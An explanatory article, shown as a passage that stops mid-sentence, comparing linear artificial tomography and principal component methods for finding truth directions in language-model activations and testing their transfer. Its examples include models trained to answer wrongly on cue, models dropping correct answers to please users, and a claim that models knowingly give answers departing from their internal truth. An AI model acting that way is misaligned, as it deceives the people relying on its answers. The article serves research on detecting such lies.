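# How truth probes transfer to new datasets: linear artificial tomography and principal component methods compared

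## What a linear truth probe is and what transfer means

A linear truth probe is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which true statements should score higher than false ones. Researchers build these probes to read a model's internal state directly, because a model can produce a false sentence even when that state carries the correct answer. For most probes, they label a set of statements true or false and use a standard statistical method to find a direction that separates the two groups. Linear artificial tomography (LAT) and principal component analysis (PCA) find a direction without labels. LAT works on differences between paired activations, and PCA looks for the direction along which a set of vectors varies most.

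A direction that separates true from false statements about cities is of little use if it works only on that topic, however it was found. Researchers therefore test it on other topics, on negated sentences, and on models that have learned to give false answers. The direction transfers if it still separates true from false statements in these new settings.

### From a sentence to a score

A language model first splits a sentence such as "The city of Beijing is in China." into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites the vector at every position, using the vectors at that position and at earlier ones. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position while the model processes a text. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions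 in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) focuses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that information in these models flows only forward, so only the vector over a sentence's last word can draw on the whole sentence. If the model computes anything about the truth of the Beijing sentence, that information should be at the end, so most probes read the last token.

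An experiment in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) supports this choice. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether the statement was true. They then reran the prompt many times, each time replacing the activation at one position and one layer with the matching activation from a prompt that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Three groups of replacements pushed the answer towards "TRUE": those at the city's name, those at the point where the model was about to answer, and those at the statement's last word and full stop. The first two groups are unsurprising, but Marks and Tegmark took the third as a sign that the model stores something about the whole statement at those positions.

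They chose the full stop, at layer 15. When they read the last word instead, the largest variation sometimes reflected the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained their probes with labels, found in early tests that the choice between the two tokens made little difference.

A direction is a vector v of the same length as the activation a. The score is their dot product:

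v·a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆

An example with invented three-number vectors shows how scoring works. If the Beijing sentence has the activation (2, −1, 3) and the direction is (1, 0, 0.5), the score is 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5. If "The city of Beijing is in Italy." has the activation (2, −1, −2), its score is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. Neither score means much alone, but the direction only needs to give the true sentence a higher score than the false one, as it does here. Classifying a single sentence also requires a threshold, here perhaps 2. Many researchers first subtract the dataset's average activation, which makes zero a natural threshold.

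Most of this work uses "true" in a narrow sense. Marks and Tegmark restrict it to plain factual statements that nobody disputes. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model writes that Paris is in Egypt, the statement is still false even though the model followed the instruction.

### Supervised directions as the yardstick

Supervised methods use the labels to find the direction, and show roughly how much a probe can extract from a given set of activations. Three of these methods come up repeatedly. In what follows, μ₊ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ₋ is the mean for the false ones.

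Difference in means, also called mass-mean, joins the two averages with an arrow:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects that arrow for noise:

v = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies, and how it varies with the others, among statements of the same truth value. Suppose the averages for true and false statements differ by 2 in each of two uncorrelated coordinates, with within-class variances of 1 and 4. Difference in means gives (2, 2), while LDA gives (2, 0.5) because it puts less weight on the noisier coordinate.

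Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and adjusts v until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible:

p(true) = σ(v·(a − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and μ is the average of all training activations.

The three methods are closely related. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression gives the LDA direction when data are unlimited and the true and false activations form two bell-shaped clouds with the same shape. If those clouds are also perfectly round, Σ only rescales the arrow and all three methods agree. Real activations are far from round. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that their data varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192.

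The choice of method therefore matters, especially for transfer, because Σ describes the noise in one dataset. If the statements also vary in another feature whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, LDA and logistic regression will tilt away from that feature to cancel its interference. This tilt helps on that dataset but may be wrong for others. Marks and Tegmark apply the Σ correction only when they test on more data of the same kind, and otherwise use the plain difference in means.

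An unsupervised method finds the direction without using labels. The result is an axis that could point either way, so researchers then use a few labels to decide which end means "true".

### Source, target and two measures

A researcher finds the direction on one dataset, the source, and tests it on a different one, the target. Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of the threshold. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 when half the statements are true.

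AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be computed without choosing a threshold. Its standard interpretation comes from radiology, where *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) shows that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased subject gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a truth probe, it is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one.

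Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 3 and 1, and two false statements scores of 2 and −1. There are four ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The true statement scores higher in every pair except the one with scores of 1 and 2, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. With the threshold at zero, accuracy is also 0.75, because the probe misclassifies only the false statement that scores 2.

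If a new prompt format shifted all the activations the same way, every score might rise by 10. The AUROC would stay at 0.75, but accuracy at the old threshold would drop to 0.5 because every statement would be classified as true. Low accuracy on a target dataset can therefore mean either that the direction is bad or only that the threshold is in the wrong place, and AUROC distinguishes the two cases. AUROC is also more forgiving than accuracy, because it doesn't test the choice of threshold that anyone using the probe as a detector on new text has to make.

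Reversing the direction in the same example gives an AUROC of 0.25. An AUROC of 0.5 means the direction carries no information about truth on the target. A value well below 0.5 is a different failure, because the direction still carries information, and a great deal of it near zero, but tends to score false statements above true ones.

### What changes between source and target

A researcher can test transfer across topics by finding a direction on statements about cities and testing it on statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." Two datasets seldom differ in topic alone, though. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that, in medical question answering, moving to a different collection of questions hurt probe performance more than changing the medical specialty or the style of language, even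 when both collections were exams. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes fitted with logistic regression, a supervised method, on different question-answering datasets often failed on one another's tasks.

The prompt format can change while the statement stays the same. Poulis and colleagues, who used only supervised probes, compared a bare statement with the same statement placed between the words "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the probe directions from the two formats were almost at right angles.

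Sentence form covers negation ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") and compounds built with "and" or "or".

Studies define difficulty in different ways. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) find directions on the easiest quarter of a dataset and test them on the hardest quarter. Poulis and colleagues count the steps a reader needs to check a statement. Their easiest statements require recalling which country a city is in, and their hardest require counting how many of five listed cities are in Germany.

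The last thing that can change is whether the model is truthful. Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". They then used supervised and unsupervised methods to find directions on Alice's prompts, and tested those directions on Bob's. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which a model dropped its original answer to agree with the user, and used only supervised probes.

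### Why accuracy on the source is not enough

Levinstein and Herrmann borrow an example from image recognition. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can score perfectly using only the ground, and it will label a cow on a beach as a camel. A truth probe can go wrong in the same way. On a typical dataset of plain, checkable facts, "true" picks out the same sentences as "true and free of negation" or "true and commonly believed", so a probe that had learned one of these properties instead would score just as well.

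Their own experiment showed something similar. They trained supervised probes (small neural networks rather than single directions) on activations from LLaMA 30b and tested them on scientific facts left out of the training data. Accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.83, but it fell to between 0.37 and 0.41 on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing.

A probe meant to detect truth may instead detect the probability the model assigns to a text, which is easy to measure. For LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark report a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of a city statement and its probability. For negated city statements the correlation is −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country. To isolate probability from truth, they trained supervised probes on text that was neither true nor false, labelled only by whether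 its last token was likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where the two are negatively correlated. Testing only on the Spanish translations would therefore make it hard to tell such a probe from a truth probe.

A transfer test rules out rival explanations for a probe's accuracy one at a time. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, worried that their unsupervised probe might only have learned whether "Yes" or "No" was more often correct in a dataset. That would not help on a dataset whose answers are "Positive" and "Negative". Their probe, contrast-consistent search, is trained so that a statement and its negation get probabilities that sum to one. It still worked when the answer words changed, which ruled out this explanation.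 The test cannot rule out a feature that correlates with truth on both datasets.

A failed transfer is also easy to misread, because a probe can fail on a new domain even when the model has a common direction for truth. The supervised probes of Ying and colleagues reached an AUROC above 0.95 on their own domains and transferred well among five types of truth, from definitions to fiction, but scored only about 0.55 on lies told to please a user. When the same researchers trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on all of them, so a common direction existed that training on one domain at a time had missed.

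### Why look for a direction without labels

Burns and colleagues note that a language model trained to imitate people may repeat their errors, and one trained to win approval may make errors that its raters cannot detect. Training a probe on human labels has the same weakness. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a supervised probe learns to predict the label, which matches the truth only if the labeller was right. If labellers share a misconception, a direction that represents what people believe fits the labels better than one that represents truth.

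Labeling also has a practical limit, because people can label only the questions they can answer, and a probe would be most valuable on the questions they can't. A supervised probe trained on the labeled questions has to transfer to the unlabeled ones, while an unsupervised method can at least use activations from the unlabeled questions when it searches for a truth direction.

A search without labels won't necessarily find truth. Levinstein and Herrmann object that the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also sum to one, so checking only for consistency does not favor truth over that property. They expect most of their objections to apply to methods based on principal components as well. That seems right, and the problem is if anything clearer there, because such a method returns whatever varies most in the vectors it receives. To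 find truth this way, researchers have to arrange those vectors so that truth varies most.

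## How linear artificial tomography finds a truth direction

Linear artificial tomography (LAT) is designed to make truth the largest source of variation in a model's activations. It prompts the model to consider whether each text is true, then subtracts one text's activations from another's to remove much of what the two share. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced LAT in *Representation Engineering* as a baseline for finding many concepts in activations, including truthfulness, risk, morality and emotion. The name alludes to brain imaging, and they call one run of the procedure a scan.

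### The prompt and the token

A scan for truthfulness starts with a set of true and false texts, which don't need to be labeled. The researcher puts every text into the same template. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the template opens with "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer:". It then gives a question and a candidate answer, and ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".

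The researcher only needs the activation at the point where that sentence breaks off, so the model doesn't have to finish it. Predicting the next word well there takes some estimate of how truthful the answer was, so the activation ought to contain one. Zou and colleagues warn that texts which differ sharply in a concept don't guarantee a clear signal on their own. With the template, even unlabelled texts or texts written by the model itself could work. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, which applied similar methods to pairs of scenarios that differ in how pleasant they are, also describes the prompt as crucial for separating the more pleasant scenarios from the less pleasant ones.

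The template's wording changes from one dataset to the next. For ARC, a collection of school science questions, it ends with "The probability of the answer being correct is". For CommonsenseQA, whose questions test everyday knowledge, it prompts the model to judge how plausible the answer is. When a direction is found with one template and tested with another, the prompt therefore changes as well as the topic. Poulis and colleagues found that a new format alone was enough to rotate their supervised directions, and nothing obvious in LAT prevents the same problem.

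For a text s, the activation is

a(s) = Rep(M, T(s))[−1]

where T(s) is the text inside the template, Rep gives the activations of model M at every token position in one layer, and −1 picks out the last position. The researcher repeats the whole procedure for each layer, so each layer gets its own direction.

The method takes the activation at the last token by default. Another natural choice is the word "truthfulness", which the Llama-2 models split into "truth", "ful" and "ness". In these models only the word's second appearance is useful, because the first comes before the answer. Encoder models such as DeBERTa process text in both directions, so for those Zou and colleagues drop the closing sentence and take the activation at the concept word in the opening sentence.

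The choice of token can matter a good deal. In one set of runs, they found directions on ARC and tested them on TruthfulQA. With the last token, accuracy was 53.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 49.7% for the 13-billion one and 64.3% for the 70-billion one. Reading "truth" instead gave 52.0%, 56.8% and 69.5%, so the default was the worse choice for the two larger models. (The concept word also tended to make scores less sensitive to misleading prompts.)

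### Pairs, differences and the first component

The researcher next splits the texts into pairs, usually between 5 and 128 of them, and subtracts one activation from the other in each pair:

d = a(s₁) − a(s₂)

Subtracting one activation from the other cancels anything that the template adds equally to both. If the two texts are about the same subject, it also removes much of the information about that subject. Zou and colleagues report that taking differences can improve results when the paired texts differ only in the concept.

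"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" pairs texts at random by default and reports that this often works well enough. Random pairing needs no labels, but it wastes many pairs. If half the texts are true, only about half the pairs will contain one true and one false text. If a quarter are true, as when a researcher uses every answer to a set of four-option questions, the share falls to about three in eight. In the remaining pairs, both texts are true or both are false, so the difference between them reflects only other features of the texts.

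The next step is to normalise each difference. The appendix to *Representation Engineering* writes only "normalize", which most naturally means dividing the vector by its length:

u = d / ‖d‖

Normalising the differences gives every pair the same weight. Suppose a scan uses five pairs and two-number activations, in which the first number reflects truth and the second reflects sentence length. Four of the differences are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 0). In the fifth pair, the sentences have the same truth value but very different lengths, and the difference is (0, 6). After subtracting the average, the squared values add up to 16 for truth and 28.8 for length, so the direction of greatest variation is sentence length. Normalising shrinks the fifth difference to (0, 1) and the others to (1, 0) or (−1, 0). After subtracting the new average, the totals are 4 for truth and 0.8 for length,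 so the direction of greatest variation is truth.

Normalising can also amplify noise. Two true statements with nearly identical activations might differ only by noise, say (0, 0.1), and dividing this difference by its length scales it up to (0, 1). Random pairing makes such cases more likely because many of its pairs contain two true or two false statements.

Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the normalised differences vary most. If ū is their average, the first principal component is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

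Σᵢ (v·(uᵢ − ū))²

Because of the squaring, a difference and its negative count about equally when the average is near zero. The true text can therefore come first or second in any pair, as long as the order varies from pair to pair. The squaring also makes v and −v fit equally well, so the researcher needs labels to choose the sign. The researcher also uses labels to pick a layer.

A new text can be scored without being paired with another. The researcher puts it into the template, reads the activation a at the same token and layer, and computes v·a. On a multiple-choice question, the prediction is the answer with the highest score. The appendix adds a step that normalises the new activation with parameters saved from the principal component step. If this only subtracts a stored average, it shifts every score by the same amount, which doesn't change the ranking but could change which scores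 pass a fixed threshold.

Because v comes from so few pairs, it depends heavily on which texts are in them. With five pairs, v is a weighted sum of five difference vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions, so any incidental feature the pairs share can affect its direction. Zou and colleagues note that a small fraction of their runs may score far below the average because the random sample contains a superficial feature that the first component picks up.

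### A second recipe, for honesty

Zou and colleagues use the procedure above for what they call concepts. They use a different procedure for functions, which are things a model does, such as lying or following instructions. In that procedure, the two members of a pair have the same text but different instructions.

To find a direction for honesty, they told a chat model in one prompt to "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world". The other prompt had "a dishonest person" in the same place. The same statement followed in both, as though the model had written it. They took the activation at every token of the statement, on the grounds that the model has to carry out the function each time it produces a token. A statement of ten tokens therefore supplies ten pairs. Writing a⁺ for the activation under the honest instruction and a⁻ for the one under the dishonest instruction,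 the vectors that go into the principal component analysis are

dᵢ = (−1)ⁱ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

The factor (−1)ⁱ reverses every second difference, because otherwise the analysis would subtract the honest–dishonest contrast along with the average.

Zou and colleagues report that, on held-out examples, the resulting direction was more than 90% accurate at identifying which of the two instructions the model had received. This accuracy does not measure how well the direction separates true statements from false ones. The experiment used only true statements, so the direction was derived without any false examples. A direction that only detected the word "dishonest" earlier in the prompt would also pass this test. Zou and colleagues also examined replies in situations that gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction to do so, which is a harder test of honesty.

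Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids asserting what is false, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. Later accounts draw this distinction less strictly. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) illustrate the field with an example inspired by Zou and colleagues. They say that the difference between a model's activations when it is instructed to be honest and when it is instructed to lie reveals how it represents truthfulness.

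The two recipes also differ in how much the researcher knows in advance. With random pairs of texts, the researcher needs no truth labels until choosing the sign and layer. In the honesty recipe, the researcher writes the instructions and so knows which instruction goes with each side of a pair. Zou and colleagues also used an existing dataset's labels to select true statements. They describe the recipe for functions as fully unsupervised, which is fair for generic texts but overstated for this experiment.

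The name LAT is now also used for procedures that omit parts of the original. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey that calls LAT foundational, allows either a supervised probe or principal component analysis in the final step. *L2V-CoT* (2025) describes LAT as taking the mean of a set of directions from positive and negative prompts, and does not mention principal components. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2025) similarly adds up normalised differences, though it gives its method another name. In a mean or a sum, the differences would largely cancel unless they were all taken in the same order, say from false to true. These variants therefore require knowing which member of each pair is which, and in that respect they are closer to difference in means than to the original LAT. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code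 Correctness* (2025) follows the older procedure, looking for correct code by subtracting paired activations and keeping the first principal component at each layer.

### The TruthfulQA results

The first test of LAT as a truth probe, by Zou and colleagues, used the three Llama-2-chat models and TruthfulQA's MC1 task, in which each question has several answers, one of them correct. They compared LAT with two methods that use the model's output. The standard method picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The other asks the model to rate an answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high". It assigns the steps values from −1 to 1 and averages these values, weighted by the model's probability for each step.

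The linear artificial tomography (LAT) directions came from three small sources outside the TruthfulQA test questions. The first was 50 examples sampled from ARC. The second was five examples that the 13-billion-parameter model had generated. The third was the six sample questions that normally accompany TruthfulQA as a prompt, each with its correct answer and a false one that the same model had written.

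| Accuracy on MC1 (%) | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Verbal rating | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| LAT, ARC | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 56.8 |
| LAT, generated examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
| LAT, sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 | 60.7 |

Asking the models about truthfulness, without reading their activations, accounted for 15 points of the rise in the average from 32.3% to about 60%. Reading activations added another 10 to 13 points, mostly from the smallest model, whose ratings were hardly better than its standard answers. For the 13-billion-parameter model, LAT with ARC examples scored 49.6%, slightly below the rating prompt's 50.3%. That difference is well within the noise, since the LAT score had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over 15 runs.

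LAT also had some help that the other two methods lacked, because its sign and layer were chosen using labelled examples. With the ARC source, there were 25 labelled examples. With the six sample questions, the same examples were used both to find the direction and to choose the layer.

Zou and colleagues take the similar accuracy of the three sources as a sign that the models have one consistent internal concept of truthfulness. The results are encouraging for transfer, because a direction from school science questions worked on questions about popular misconceptions, where the model's own output did badly. But three directions can reach similar accuracy without being similar, so comparing the directions would give better evidence of a single concept. The results with generated examples may also be less steady than they look. Their standard deviations were between 0.3 and 1.9 points, compared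 with 3.6 to 4.6 for ARC, but each ARC run drew a new sample, while every run with generated examples used the same handful.

They also conclude that the low standard scores are largely due to dishonesty, meaning that the models knowingly give answers that depart from their internal concept of truth. This doesn't follow from the scores, because the standard method measures which answer is the most probable text, and a popular misconception can be very probable because people repeat it so often. A model can assign high probability to a sentence without asserting it. The experiment does show, at least for the smallest model, that the activations held usable information about correctness that neither of the two output-based methods recovered.

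### Five question sets and a comparison with CCS

Zou and colleagues also compared LAT with few-shot prompting, which places a few solved examples before the question. They used the Llama-2 base models and five sets of questions: OpenbookQA, CommonsenseQA, the easy and challenge sections of ARC, and RACE, a reading comprehension test. Both methods had the same number of examples, from three for RACE to 25 for ARC. LAT found the direction without using the examples' answers, and used labels only to choose the direction's sign and the layer. LAT's scores are averages over ten runs.

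| Few-shot / LAT accuracy (%) | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 45.4 / 54.7 | 48.2 / 60.4 | 51.6 / 62.5 | 48.4 / 59.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 57.8 / 62.6 | 67.3 / 68.3 | 78.5 / 75.1 | 67.9 / 68.7 |
| ARC, easy | 80.1 / 80.3 | 84.9 / 86.3 | 88.7 / 92.6 | 84.6 / 86.4 |
| ARC, challenge | 53.1 / 53.2 | 59.4 / 64.1 | 67.3 / 79.9 | 59.9 / 65.7 |
| RACE | 46.2 / 45.9 | 50.0 / 62.9 | 52.4 / 72.1 | 49.5 / 60.3 |

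LAT had the higher average on all five datasets, though by less than one point on CommonsenseQA. It scored lower for the largest model on CommonsenseQA and slightly lower for the smallest model on RACE. On the two ARC datasets, its advantage for the smallest model was close to zero.

The biggest gains were on OpenbookQA and RACE. On RACE, the 70-billion-parameter model was only 2.4 points better than the 13-billion one with few-shot prompting, but 9.2 points better with LAT. Few-shot prompting may have been a poor measure of what the larger model could work out from a passage. For these models, a handful of unlabelled examples was usually enough to find a usable direction. The results don't measure transfer, because each direction came from the same dataset as the questions.

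The last comparison was between LAT and contrast-consistent search (CCS), the unsupervised probe of Burns and colleagues. On a large DeBERTa model, LAT averaged 82% over six datasets and CCS averaged 69%, but the gap varied widely between datasets. On COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, LAT scored 90% and CCS 61%. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, LAT scored 70% and CCS 68%.

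The 13-point difference between LAT and CCS can't be attributed to the algorithms alone, because the two methods used different prompts and token positions. Zou and colleagues copied the CCS scores from the paper by Burns and colleagues instead of rerunning the method. For LAT, they wrote their own templates, such as "Consider the amount of plausible reasoning in the scenario:", and took the activation at the concept word. Changing either the prompt or the token position can change accuracy by several points, even with the same algorithm. A fair test would run both algorithms on the same activations.

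## How principal component methods find a truth direction

PCA, the last step of linear artificial tomography (LAT), can also find a truth direction without random pairs. Its three main variants differ in what the researcher subtracts before looking for the direction of greatest variation.

### From the covariance matrix to the first component

PCA first subtracts the average activation μ from each of the n activations, then computes the covariance matrix:

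C = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − μ)(aᵢ − μ)ᵀ

For activations of 4,096 numbers, C is a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. C is computed without the labels, so it includes all the variation among statements, while the matrix in linear discriminant analysis (LDA) includes only the variation among statements with the same truth value.

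If v is a direction of length 1, the scores v·a have variance vᵀCv. The first principal component maximises this variance, and at the maximum v satisfies

Cv = λv

so C stretches v without turning it. Such a vector is an eigenvector of C, and the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ shows that λ is also the variance along v, so the first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

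If each activation consists of two numbers with variances of 5 and 2 and a covariance of 2, multiplying the covariance matrix C by (2, 1) gives (12, 6). This is six times (2, 1), so (2, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 6. The other eigenvector, (1, −2), has eigenvalue 1. The first principal component therefore points along (2, 1) and accounts for 6/7 of the total variance.

### Plain PCA and the condition for truth to lead

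Plain PCA runs this calculation on the activations of the statements themselves and subtracts only their overall mean. Suppose half the statements are true, and let δ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the gap between the true and false averages. The overall mean lies halfway between them, so each average sits δ/2 away from it, on opposite sides. The covariance then splits into two parts:

C = W + δδᵀ/4

W is the average of the covariance matrices for true and false statements. It measures all the variation among statements with the same truth value, such as differences in topic, length and format. The variance along a direction v is vᵀWv + (v·δ)²/4, where δ is the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. Only the second term comes from the difference in truth value.

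The condition is simplest when δ is itself an eigenvector of W. Let w be the within-class variance along δ, and let w′ be the largest within-class variance in any direction at right angles to it. Truth leads if

‖δ‖²/4 + w > w′

Suppose the true and false averages are 4 apart and the variance within each class along that line is 1. The total variance along the truth direction is then 4 + 1 = 5. If topic has a variance of 9, the first component captures topic. A threshold halfway between the true and false averages would still classify about 98% of statements correctly if the two groups are bell-shaped, because it is two standard deviations from each average. If the researcher uses a narrower set of topics and the topic variance falls to 3, the first component captures truth instead, although the model represents truth exactly as before.

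When δ is not an eigenvector of W, the first component usually mixes truth with other features that vary a lot. Truth contributes less to this mix when the dataset has unequal numbers of true and false statements. If a share p of the statements is true, the factor 1/4 becomes p(1 − p), which is only 0.09 when 90% are true.

The difficulty also arises outside language models. *PCA++*, a paper on learning from paired observations, describes standard PCA as limited whenever structured background noise hides a signal that occupies few dimensions. Marks and Tegmark found a clear example with statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." When the numbers started from one, the top components mostly reflected the sizes of the numbers. They therefore used only numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, a range over which LLaMA-13B's representation of size changes less.

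### What plots of true and false statements showed

Marks and Tegmark gave each of their main datasets a fixed template and a single topic, so that little varied except truth. They ran plain PCA on each dataset and plotted every statement by its scores on the top two components. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, true statements separated clearly from false ones. There was no useful separation in the early layers. It appeared quickly in the early-middle layers, and somewhat later for compound statements built with "and".

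These plots are good evidence that truth can be one of the largest sources of variation in activations, but weaker evidence that plain PCA would find it on its own. Two groups can look separate in a plot even when the line between them is diagonal to both components, and the colours that mark the groups as true and false come from labels. The datasets were also about as favourable to the method as possible.

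The separation was less consistent when several datasets were plotted together. The first component of the city statements also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including some that other researchers had assembled with much less control over wording and topic. But in LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to that for "smaller than" statements. In LLaMA-2-70B, both sets separated along the same direction. In LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest model, the same statements were grouped by surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty".

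In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false city statements was opposite to the direction that separated true from false negations of those statements. The two directions were roughly at right angles by layer 12 and aligned in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents two features here. One is truth, and the other is something like close association, which links "Beijing" with "China" whether or not the sentence contains "not". Write t for the difference that truth makes to an activation and c for the difference that close association makes. True city statements are also the closely associated ones, while for negated statements it is the other way round, so the gaps between true and false are

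δ = t + c for plain statements

δ′ = t − c for negated statements

If t and c are at right angles, the dot product of the two gaps is ‖t‖² − ‖c‖². It is negative when association is stronger, zero when the two features are equally strong, and positive when truth is stronger. If the model computes association first and truth later, that would explain the order seen across the layers. Plain PCA could also go wrong on a mixture of the two datasets, because where association dominates, the first component ranks one half of the data correctly and the other half in reverse order.

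### Grouped PCA

Researchers can keep topic out of the first component by choosing a narrow dataset or by using grouped PCA. In grouped PCA, they collect several answers to each question, average the answers' activations, and subtract that average from each answer's activation before running PCA. This removes what the answers to a question share, including the question's subject, most of its wording and its format, and leaves the differences between the answers.

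The online report *How well do truth probes generalise?* tested eight methods on Llama-2-13b-chat and found that grouped PCA did significantly better across datasets than plain PCA. For some datasets with several possible answers, the report used labels to pick one true and one false answer per question, so its use of PCA was not entirely unsupervised.

With two answers, the arithmetic is simple. Let d be the activation of one answer minus the activation of the other. The average lies halfway between them, so the two vectors that remain are d/2 and −d/2. They cancel out on average, and their covariance is

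E[ddᵀ]/4

where E is the average over questions. It does not matter which answer comes first, because reversing d leaves ddᵀ unchanged.

The truth signal weakens as the number of answers grows. If one answer in k is true, truth contributes δδᵀ(k − 1)/k² to the covariance. The factor (k − 1)/k² is 1/4 for two answers and 3/16 for four. With more than two answers, the false ones also differ from each other in ways unrelated to truth.

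Grouping cannot remove a difference that recurs between the answers to every question. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Egypt" end in different countries, but the pair of countries changes from question to question, so these differences point in many directions while the truth difference recurs. If the answers to every question end in "Yes" or "No", the difference between those two words also recurs.

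### Contrast-pair PCA

A contrast pair is the same question completed with two opposite answers, one of them true. Burns and colleagues give the example "Are cats mammals?", followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". They point out two obvious reasons the two activations differ: the texts end in different words, and only one text is true. To remove the difference due to wording, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then run PCA on the difference between the two activations in each pair.

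Let d now always be the "Yes" activation minus the "No" activation, g the difference the two words make, and e whatever else differs within the pair. Then

d = g + δ + e if "Yes" is right

d = g − δ + e if "No" is right

If each answer is right half the time and e averages to zero, the truth terms cancel in the mean of d, which I will write as m, leaving m = g. Suppose also that e is unrelated to which answer is right, and call its covariance N. The two methods then work on different matrices:

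Grouped PCA: E[ddᵀ]/4 = (mmᵀ + δδᵀ + N)/4

Contrast-pair PCA: Cov(d) = E[ddᵀ] − mmᵀ = δδᵀ + N

Grouped PCA keeps the term mmᵀ, which comes from the gap between the words "Yes" and "No", while contrast-pair PCA removes it. Suppose the word gap has length 6, the truth gap has length 4 and is at right angles to it, and there is no noise. The matrix for grouped PCA then has a variance of 36/4 = 9 along the word gap and 16/4 = 4 along truth, so its first component separates "Yes" from "No". The matrix for contrast-pair PCA has a variance of zero along the word gap and 16 along truth, so its first component separates true from false.

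*How well do truth probes generalise?* treats grouped PCA as the method of Burns and colleagues under another name. That is right only when m is zero, or when it happens not to affect which direction leads. With answers such as "France" and "Egypt" placed in random order, m is close to zero and the two methods give nearly the same component. With fixed answer words they can give entirely different ones. (LAT differs from both in its random pairs and normalised differences.)

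Subtracting the mean for each answer can also remove some of the truth signal, because the mean may contain it. If "Yes" is right for a share p of the questions, m becomes g + (2p − 1)δ, and the truth part of Cov(d) shrinks to 4p(1 − p)δδᵀ. This leaves 36% of the truth variance when p is 90%, about 4% at 99%, and none at 100%. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* objects that Burns and colleagues used only balanced training sets, and that a method that depends on this balance is not truly unsupervised. The objection is fair, because balancing a dataset by its answers requires knowing the answers.

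Experimental results only partly match the formula. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B and varied the share of correct solutions in a training set of school mathematics problems. With only correct solutions, contrast-pair PCA did much worse than with a balanced set, as the formula predicts. With only incorrect solutions, it surprised them by doing about as well as with the balanced set, or better. This is possibly because the truth gap is larger for some problems than for others, so subtracting an average would leave some variation along the truth direction. However, that does not explain why the method worked with only incorrect solutions but did poorly with only correct ones.

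### Contrast-consistent search

The variance that contrast-pair PCA maximises can be split by answer. If s(Yes) and s(No) are the scores of the two members of a pair, then

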